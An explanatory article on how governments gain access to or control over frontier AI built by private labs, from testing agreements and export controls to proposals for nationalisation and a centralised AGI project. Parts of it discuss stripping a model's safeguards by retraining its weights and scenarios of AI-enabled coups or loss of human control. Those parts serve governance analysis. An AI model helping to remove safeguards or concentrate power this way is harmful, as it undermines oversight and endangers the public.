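# Government Access to Frontier AI Built by Private Companies, and Whether States Keep or Seize New Capabilities

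## What it means for a state to get, keep or take a technology

States want technologies that bear on war, espionage and economic strength. Many past strategic technologies were developed in government laboratories or with government money, but the most capable AI systems are built by private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which sell access to the public. A government can buy access on the same terms as any other customer, or it can demand more. During 2026, what had been a specialist debate about how much more governments can demand, and by what right, became a public dispute.

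People on all sides tend to use the word "nationalisation", which is too broad. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* breaks it down into who has custody of a system, who may release it, who has access to it and who has the final say over its use. Seizing a company is at the far end of this wide range of state control.

### Five claims, from seeing to owning

A state can claim the right to see a private technology, use it first, limit who else may use it, direct how the company works, or own the technology. As a rule, each of these claims leaves the company less to decide than the one before it.

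Seeing a system means getting reports on it or testing it. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. These tests can give officials unusually detailed knowledge of a model, because developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The company still decides what to release and when.

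A state has first use of a technology when it gets the working system before other customers do. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary way for developers to provide this. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", organisations that may use a powerful model before its general release or without one. A month may be enough for the government to patch some of its own networks or look for holes in somebody else's, but its advantage begins to shrink once the next user has access.

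Limiting a technology means restricting its use by others. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, reported for Bloomberg that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get US permission before letting any foreign national use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department acted under export controls, which require a government licence to send specified technology abroad or release it to foreign nationals, and it withdrew the restriction on 30 June. Such a limit adds nothing to what the state itself can do. Exclusive access, where the state uses a technology while others go without, requires a government to use the technology itself as well as limit others' use.

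A state directs a company when it influences what the company trains, which uses it permits and how it guards its systems. The examples so far are mostly mild. According to CNA's December 2026 report *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the year. They also agreed to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance with the accord. An order to train a model for a military purpose that the company had refused would be a much harsher form of direction.

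Ownership is the most familiar claim a state can have, but in some ways the least informative, because the size of a state's stake in a company may not match its control over it. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, which takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank, lists among them about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. A 10% stake does not by itself let a government run a company, while a golden share carries special rights over a company's decisions, out of proportion to its size. A government that cares about what a laboratory does may therefore get more from a contract or a rule than from shares.

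A state can take stronger control of a technology without first trying weaker forms. The Cairo Review expects Washington to move from visibility to conditional permission and then to close operational ties, with nationalisation a serious option only if those fail or a crisis intervenes. Yet the export restriction on Anthropic came ten days after an order that set out a voluntary path and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. States can also get similar access by compulsion or by agreement. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results. The testing agreements of 2026 also let officials see what models can do, but companies entered them voluntarily.

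In the narrow sense, nationalisation is the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* uses the word more broadly. It counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as the beginnings of nationalisation, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. That is true on its definition, but investors, courts and employees will want to know whether a company has changed hands, and they cannot learn this from the word when it is used so broadly. Many writers use "soft nationalisation" for growing state control, through contracts, rules and pressure, over companies that stay in private hands.

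### Keeping and seizing

Keeping and seizing are easy to confuse because both can leave the state with something others lack. A state keeps a technology when it withholds a capability it already has, as when an intelligence agency finds a new way to break a cipher and tells nobody. It seizes a technology when it takes a capability it lacks from someone who has it, for instance by ordering a company to hand over a copy of its best model.

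A state can keep a technology to itself only while it is ahead of private firms. Once they reach parity, meaning their technology does what the state's own systems do, secrecy about the government's version protects little. Seizing a technology makes sense when the state is behind, or at least when a private firm has something the government could not readily make for itself. Because keeping and seizing make sense under different conditions, a long record of governments keeping their own discoveries secret would not show that they are disposed to take other people's.

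Keeping a technology and seizing one also harm different people. When a state keeps a discovery to itself, the public goes without a benefit it may not know exists, and usually nobody is in a position to sue. Seizure obviously harms the company that owned the technology, which has lawyers, investors and staff who can resign.

Some measures fit neither description. The US government can issue a secrecy order that forbids an inventor from disclosing the content of a patent application. The inventor keeps the invention and the government may have no use for it, but the rest of the world does not learn of it. On the ladder, this is a severe limit on others. Access to private AI is another mixed case. The Cairo Review mentions reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If so, the agency could build up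 a store of secret capabilities by keeping the weaknesses it found to itself, without seizing the model.

### Frontier models, weights and queries

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. A model leaves the frontier when better ones arrive. Executive Order 14409 defines a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", as a model that the National Security Agency judges to pass a classified threshold of hacking capability. The order leaves officials to set that threshold, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to lawmakers.

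A trained model is a set of computer files containing its weights, a vast quantity of numbers that training adjusts until the system produces useful output. The weights are what the company gets for the money it spends on training. Anyone with a copy of them, suitable software and enough specialised chips can run the model.

Most users never have access to the weights. They send a query through an app or an API (a way for one program to call another), and computers under the company's control run the model and return an answer. The company can record the traffic, refuse a request, change the model overnight, or cut off one customer or all of them at once. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m., and it announced the same day that it was removing access for all users.

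A holder of the weights escapes that kind of control. A government with its own copy could run the model in a sealed facility, ask it questions the company never sees, retrain it to drop its refusals, and keep using it after a dispute with the company. The safeguards are less integral to the model than customers might suppose. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's explanation that the two products share one underlying model, and that Mythos 5 is the version with certain safeguards lifted. Whoever holds the weights can choose whether to run the model with those safeguards.

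This is why theft worries officials more than misuse by any single customer might. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has. His comparison holds whether or not the theft is happening, because a thief with the weights can do things that a paying customer cannot.

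A government that takes a copy of a model's weights gets that model, but not the researchers, data or computing power needed to produce the next one. Because the frontier keeps moving, the copy will soon be out of date. A state that wants to stay at the frontier needs either a continuing claim on the company or the ability to train models itself.

Some developers give their models' weights away. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in this "open-weight" form on 16 June 2026, and the Commerce Department's testing centre later assessed it, according to a notice on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. Any government with the necessary chips can then obtain and run the whole model without asking permission, and no government, including China's, can reliably recall the copies.

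These systems are awkward for every state because one model can serve commerce, hacking and war. Developers train it for general skills that can be used for many purposes. The clearest case is software, where finding a flaw is the first step in repairing it and also a large part of an attacker's work. Anthropic says the demonstration that alarmed officials in June 2026 amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws, which people who defend computer systems do every day. Anthropic was arguing its own case, and the government had given the company few specifics. Still, a request to find flaws looks much the same whether a defender or an intruder types it. The general ability to read, summarise and plan is also useful to military staff, and the Pentagon has had its own generative AI hub, GenAI.mil, since December 2025.

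The Congressional Research Service likens advanced models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and dual-use goods, covers those technologies for that reason. The comparison is limited because a laser manufacturer can sell one grade of device and withhold another, whereas Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model behind different safeguards. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the commercial version. A measure aimed at a few hackers or foreign agents affected all of them.

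### The American agencies and their names

Four American bodies recur in the events of 2025 and 2026. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has had the Department of War as an official second name since September 2025. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within that department, breaks into foreign communications and protects US government networks, so it has reasons both to exploit software flaws and to fix them. The Commerce Department runs the export controls that it used against Anthropic. CAISI, the centre that tests AI models, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

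The Biden administration founded CAISSI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* describes. It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report of a plan to have three of CAISSI's senior officials answer to the White House.

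Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, official US documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The order's preamble describes the powers of the newest systems in grand terms, but its definition of SI is the existing statutory definition of AI, as the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) adds that the order changes no statute and puts no obligation on private parties. The Pentagon then renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. In an official US document, therefore, the phrase need not mean a machine that far exceeds human ability, which is what researchers and philosophers have usually meant by "superintelligence".

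### Three positions

Some people argue that the state should control the strongest AI, some for national security and others for democratic reasons. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* takes the democratic view and proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Others would leave AI with private companies. Adam Thierer argues for this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he says that calls for state control recur with every major technology and that the present ones are the latest. A third group favours partial control, in which the companies stay private but the state gets early access, sets conditions and perhaps holds shares on the public's behalf.

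These camps disagree about facts as well as values. They dispute whether private firms have overtaken the state's own laboratories, and whether the two are in a race at all. They also differ over the history of private inventions that governments took or restricted, and of government leads that passed to the commercial sector. Supporters of state control have to believe that a laboratory will keep inventing after the government takes charge of it. Supporters of private control have to believe that companies can be trusted with capabilities that interest armies and spies, and those who prefer the middle course that a state can take some control without going on to take full control. American law bears on all three positions because it determines how much the government could take without a new act of Congress. How governments treated AI companies in 2025 and 2026 is also relevant to all three.

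## The case for state control of the strongest AI

People who want the state to control the most powerful AI systems have two different reasons. Some fear that foreign governments will steal the technology, or that a company will control something as dangerous as an army. Others object to a few executives and investors owning a technology that everybody else has to live with. Either argument can support a government-run laboratory, but the two groups would want that laboratory to do different things, and evidence for one argument is often irrelevant to the other.

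### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the national security argument in his book-length essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives by about 2030. His case for a government project has five premises.

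His first premise is that superintelligence could make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. He therefore classes it with nuclear weapons rather than with the internet. His other premises depend heavily on the first. If AI turns out to be a useful but ordinary military technology, the armed forces can buy it as they buy aircraft.

Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence is a weapon, the government's existing chain of command should control it, rather than a chief executive. An executive with sole control might be able to overthrow the government without the staff's help, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. He prefers the existing system, with its courts, legislature and officers who refuse illegal orders, because it has kept armed force in check for a long time. He writes that the AI labs' special governance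 arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested, presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

The US Air Force commands bombers that Boeing built, so the state can arguably control how a weapon is used without making it. Aschenbrenner partly answers this objection in a footnote, noting that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one. A trained model is more like the assembled bomb, because it is complete and usable on the developer's own computers as soon as training ends.

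Aschenbrenner considers his premise about spying nearly enough by itself to make the case for state control, and he devotes a chapter to it, *Lock Down the Labs*. He argues that China could steal both the weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the techniques that let a lab get more capability from the same chips. He thinks these secrets could be worth a tenfold increase in computing power to China. By his account, thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets in 2024, and almost nobody had checked their backgrounds. He believes companies could protect themselves against ordinary commercial espionage, as secretive trading firms do, but not against Chinese intelligence at full effort. A security expert he cites estimated that even after a private crash programme, China would probably still get the weights if it made the theft its top priority, and that getting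 the odds below 10% would more or less take a government project.

The fourth premise concerns safety. Competing labs may rush through the most dangerous stage of development even if each would rather slow down. A country that was well ahead could use part of its lead to be cautious, for instance by delaying a training run for three months while researchers investigated a warning sign. Private labs would have to coordinate to do the same. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for a period when the situation changes every week, though he admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

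Lastly, he argues that only a government could stabilise relations with other countries. It could combine the labs' chips and researchers, defend data centres against attack, and offer other states a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves. He models this on the wartime agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt to pool their atomic research and on the later nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

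Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is a forecast and that the project need not involve literal nationalisation. The labs might deal with the Pentagon much as Lockheed Martin does, or they might form a more or less voluntary joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would pay, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials. Once the danger had passed, companies could develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology for the 707 airliner.

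Aschenbrenner's technical predictions have so far held up better than his political ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the predictions with events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or stayed on course. This weakens an early objection from Kannegieter (2024), who argued in Lawfare that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But by then the labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for any such project. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so Aschenbrenner may yet be right. For now, it seems that a government can still choose to deal with several private companies even as AI becomes militarily important.

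### The call for a new Manhattan Project

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first of the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

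Under the proposal, Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that moves defence orders ahead of commercial ones. A chip supplier would have to fill a DX order before serving its other customers.

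The proposed Manhattan Project for AGI is milder than its name suggests. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and he described the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme in the same way. The commission left the mechanics to the executive branch, so it did not settle who would hold the finished weights, which matters most if the aim is to keep a weapon out of private hands.

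Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of humans losing control of AGI. He acknowledged risks along the way, and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. That answer does not address whether either government could control what it had built, and a race would leave less time to find out. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, complained on the day of publication that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

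The commission's later reports have covered AI more broadly. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that in 2025 it urged a broad initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI. By November 2026 Kuiken was vice chair. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes AI measures that include independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models before Americans use them in critical infrastructure or other sensitive settings. Exporters of advanced chips to China would also have to show that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Such rules restrict what China can sell and buy, and would work whether or not the US government had its own AI laboratory.

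### Public ownership for democratic reasons

In their essay on Schneier on Security, security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for public ownership for reasons that have little to do with China. They propose it only if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, which they think could happen. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose most of their value within months. The best ones perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. A company may therefore make a product useful to hundreds of millions of people and never earn back what it spends.

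If the companies failed, Schneier and Sanders would split each into two parts. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The data centres would become a locally or regionally owned utility, like water or electricity, with rules to balance what users pay against the cost of new equipment. Executives and investors would get no generous payouts, and researchers would earn civil service pay. The public would get open models funded without advertising and trained only on properly licensed data. The laboratories would also stop trying to build AGI, which Schneier and Sanders call a fanciful and anti-social goal.

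The condition had not been met when Schneier and Sanders wrote. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter, with annualised revenue close to $47 billion in May 2026, although OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for the year. The argument also weakens itself, because if free models really are only months behind, the public could get most of the benefit by running those instead of taking on two very expensive laboratories. The better reason for a rescue is probably the staff, whom Schneier and Sanders rate highly, but civil service pay would make them hard to keep.

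*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column by the journalist Spencer Ackerman published on the news site Zeteo on 30 October 2026, calls for nationalising the companies without waiting for them to fail. Many readers took it for a bailout plan, so three days later he published *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* to correct them. France paid large sums to the owners when it nationalised companies in the 1980s, but Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act and pay the owners of the AI companies nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty, meaning that the people should control a weapon of mass destruction, rather than a handful of very rich men.

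Ackerman's evidence comes largely from the companies. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and he condemns people who believe this and keep building. He also allows that such forecasts may be a way to raise share prices before the companies go public. He thinks the companies are untrustworthy in either case, but the case for confiscation is weaker if the danger is mostly exaggerated, because the public would then be seizing something much less important than a weapon.

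Ackerman and Aschenbrenner both describe AI as a weapon that no executive should command, but Aschenbrenner wants the security agencies at the centre of the project, while Ackerman counts the companies' growing ties to those agencies among the reasons to act. Schneier and Sanders disagree with Aschenbrenner even more, because a laboratory that published its models would give China the files he wants to keep in a guarded building. A sealed military site would also give the public very little say over the work done there. "State control" therefore covers institutions that could not be combined, and a government that took over a lab for either security or public control would disappoint people who had supported the takeover for the other purpose.

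All the democratic proposals also depend on who is in government. Some commenters on Schneier's blog liked public enterprise in principle but expected the present administration to use the laboratories for authoritarian ends. Aschenbrenner says his argument holds regardless of the administration. It is hard to claim the same for a case for public ownership based on democratic accountability, because it depends on a Congress willing and able to supervise the work.

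### What Karp and Altman said

In 2026 the heads of some technology companies began to talk openly about nationalisation. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to the US military. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, he told a technology summit that an industry that threatened white-collar jobs while turning its back on the military would bring nationalisation on itself. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, replied online that this was a good point. Lichtenberg reports that by June Karp was saying that people who wanted to nationalise the labs had momentum, and that he had been warning other executives for six months. Karp was not recommending nationalisation. He advised companies to be more disciplined, and in particular to stop crediting AI for layoffs that had other causes.

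Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. The journalist Casey Newton did not think Altman wanted nationalisation at present. Altman had meanwhile been pitching officials on a government ownership stake, a much smaller step.

These remarks show that executives took the possibility of state control seriously, but they are weaker evidence that it would be a good idea, or even that it was near. Karp's company benefits when AI firms cooperate with the Pentagon, and warning them about nationalisation is a useful way to urge them to do so. Altman's comment is more interesting because it runs against his apparent interest, but he gave little reason for it.

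### How a centralised project might work

Most advocates of a government project say little about how it would run from day to day. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) provides much of this detail in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, drawing on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. She examines how to reduce the danger if the United States centralises AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. She warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving things as they are.

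She imagines a single project under direct government control, which might not require buying the companies. The government could instead direct so much of the chip supply to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though the legal basis for this is contested. Inside the project, separate safety teams would pursue different lines of research, because nobody yet knows which will work.

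The technical staff would have to report on their models at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and also whenever a model's effective computing power grew by a set amount or the model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. OpenAI already tests its models at every doubling of this measure, and Anthropic at every fourfold increase. Hastings-Woodhouse would set the threshold for reporting well below the threshold for a halt, so that the leadership had time to react.

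For emergencies, she borrows from CRITIC, a US intelligence system from 1959 that sends urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials at the same time. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision would have a formal channel that had to resolve their complaint, and a representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous.

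A board of experts in AI risk would oversee the technical teams. Congress would give it legal power to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Before each new stage, the project would have to make a positive case that going ahead was safe, and the leadership or technical staff could call an emergency pause. One team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, separately from the people responsible for reducing it. Another would follow rival countries' progress and prepare for events such as theft of the weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The project would also develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI, possibly using controls built into chips, in case diplomacy began to look safer than continuing.

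The design is hard to reconcile with the USCC's proposal for a project dedicated to winning a race, because Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders who remain open to giving up that goal. A board that can stop the work is only useful if the president and Congress accept its decisions, and they would be under the most pressure to overrule it when a rival seemed close behind. Unlike Aschenbrenner's forecast, her design does give a specific person or body the authority to stop the work.

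Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that any national project would be safe enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, and they rate the risks of several possible futures. Compared with today's light regulation, they think a US national project would lower the risk of terrorists or other malicious actors misusing AI from high to low, because fewer people would have access. The risk of humans losing control would stay high, and the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule would both rise from medium to high. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers with a clear preference, not measurements, but they bear on Aschenbrenner's last two premises. Merging the labs would end the race between American companies, but it may well make the race between countries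 worse.

### Whether the state keeps secrets better

Aschenbrenner's security premise is the easiest to test because both companies and governments have a record. He judged the companies harshly, but with some evidence. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, admitted in 2024 to being at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He also cites the indictment of a Google employee accused of stealing AI code for use in China. The man pasted the code into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, stating that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs, but this is an assessment rather than a documented case.

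Aschenbrenner also quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thought spies could get into the American labs by bribing cleaners to plug devices into laptops, and said he assumed China was downloading the labs' research and code every night. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more modest claim that AI companies are far from having security that could stop a state.

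Governments have lost far more in publicly known breaches. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, copied a huge number of classified documents and gave them to journalists. From 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the same agency, and in 2017 other attackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. Hackers also took about 22 million security clearance files from the US government's personnel office, a breach that Aschenbrenner himself lists as proof of what foreign spies can do. Soviet agents even infiltrated the original Manhattan Project.

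The Shadow Brokers case is the closest parallel to stolen weights. The NSA had a secret capability held as computer files, and it could not get them back once someone had copied them. Snowden is a problem for the premise for a different reason. He held a security clearance, and vetting staff is one of the main things Aschenbrenner wants the state to do. The stolen clearance files were also a product of that vetting.

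The public record shows that moving the weights into government hands would not in itself make them secure. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which supports stronger government involvement, concedes that securing a national project would not be easy. But the record does not show that companies are safer. Intelligence agencies have faced the world's best spies for decades, while AI labs have been prime targets for only a few years. A company may also be slower to notice a theft, and unnoticed thefts cannot be counted.

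Aschenbrenner accepts that the government's record is imperfect, but argues that private companies have an incentive to refuse strict security. If it slows a lab's research by 10%, a company that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors. The country is still better off if every lab accepts the delay, because 90% of the progress, kept secret, gives it a larger lead than 100% that a rival country steals at once. The state can also threaten leakers with prison and put military guards around a data centre, which no company can do.

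This is a good argument for compulsory security but a weaker one for a government project. A rule that bound every lab equally would remove the competitive penalty while leaving the companies in private hands. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to keep weights from determined states without government assistance, but assistance can take many forms, and one is already under way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs and national security leaders, who are drawing up a technical plan for defences against the most capable states. Its co-lead said in the talk *Security* that the aim was to give American labs the option of adopting such defences within three years.

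A company can still decline an option, which is why the incentive argument matters. Security may also slow research by more than the 10% Aschenbrenner gives as an illustration. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security good enough to stop a state would slow research a lot, including AI safety research. A government that ordered such security would have to decide how much delay to accept, whether in a company's laboratory or its own.

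## The case for leaving AI with private companies

Opponents of state control argue that it would slow invention, that it would give the strongest AI to whoever already controls the army and the police, and that other countries would see a national AI project as a threat. Each argument could be right even if the others are wrong, and they don't all favour the same policy. People who worry about invention usually want few rules for AI companies, while people who fear tyranny may want strict ones.

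### State control and the pace of invention

On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to Fortune (2026), a public fund would hold the shares and give ordinary Americans votes, seats on company boards and dividends. Six days later, Adam Thierer published an essay for the R Street Institute opposing equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships as well as outright government ownership.

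Thierer's economic argument is that markets discover things no planner could know in advance. Many firms try many ideas, and most fail. A government that part-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and its officials would tend to protect what already existed. Thierer points out that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. He also expects part-owned companies to put their effort into pleasing politicians.

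Thierer draws on three episodes from American history. The first is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn had written in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to confuse the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. When President Carter brought him in to reform the board in the late 1970s, Kahn decided that only abolishing it would help passengers, and he worked with Congress to do so. Thierer's second case is communications, where government ownership of the airwaves, licensing and controls on prices and entry protected regional and national monopolies, and markets stagnated. His third case, the internet, is a counterexample because entrepreneurs could experiment there without asking permission.

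The airline and communications cases mostly concern regulation of private companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board did not own the airlines, so its record is more relevant to licensing AI companies than to running a public laboratory. On ownership, Thierer cites OECD reports that state-owned firms suffer from political interference and patronage. He also mentions that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The U.S. Steel case is better evidence for his argument, because the government used its rights over a company for a political purpose within about a year of getting them.

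The internet supports Thierer's argument less well than Thierer suggests. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists it with GPS among projects that began in US defence and later became civilian. The telephone monopoly also ran Bell Labs, whose researchers invented the transistor. AEI's *On AI's 70th Birthday, a Warning About Excessive Regulation* concedes that nobody can know whether antitrust decrees slowed the development of AI, because history has no control groups, and that Bell Labs went on producing groundbreaking research. Studies that compare inventions kept secret with similar ones that were not are better evidence than these examples.

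David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, bases his case on the present market. In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he observed that the leading models had similar scores and that companies kept overtaking one another. He took this as evidence against the idea that one model would improve itself until nobody could catch up. He wrote that five major American companies were competing at the frontier, and that open models offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, found it unclear which five companies he meant. Sacks admitted that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended, which would remove much of his reason for trusting the market.

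Sacks also has money at stake. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that he co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in AI and defence companies, and that he now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers.

Critics such as Belfield reply that investors, competitors and limited cash push companies to release systems quickly, and that companies do not bear all of the harm if something goes wrong. Some of the speed that Thierer values may therefore come from doing less testing. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competition can also improve safety, because companies have reasons to examine rivals' systems and to publish safety research. Companies will also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer, but customers often can't.

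Open markets do not always stay open either. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* describes how the open internet let new firms in before a handful of platforms came to dominate search, social media, mobile operating systems and digital advertising. Sometimes the state creates competition. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) notes that Congress rewrote communications law in 1996 partly because established firms controlled facilities that any competitor would need. Thierer would accept broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, so he may be closer to these critics than his language about "AI socialism" implies.

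Some evidence already supports his warning about companies courting politicians. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) interprets such stakes as something companies give up to avoid attacks from the president. If so, OpenAI was trying to please politicians before the government owned any of it.

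### One project and the concentration of power

In June 2026, Sacks warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He thinks a central government AI could rewrite history, watch citizens on a large scale and make public benefits conditional on approved behaviour. Thierer has a similar worry about speech, and cites threats by Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, against broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. But private ownership did not protect those broadcasters from government pressure.

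In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examine the danger in much more detail. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and that any of these people may refuse. They ask what would happen if AI could do all of these jobs. The systems they consider surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy, and can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. In April 2025 the researchers thought such systems were far beyond existing AI but plausible within five or ten years.

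One estimate of how large an AI workforce might be divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. The largest AI company might have about 10²³ operations per second by 2030, and estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used each operation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of its AI. Even the low figure would be a very large staff for one person to command.

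A takeover could begin inside the laboratory. As AI systems replace human researchers, the project loses the people most likely to notice and report misconduct. The project's head or a senior official can then claim sole use of the best systems, citing security or productivity.

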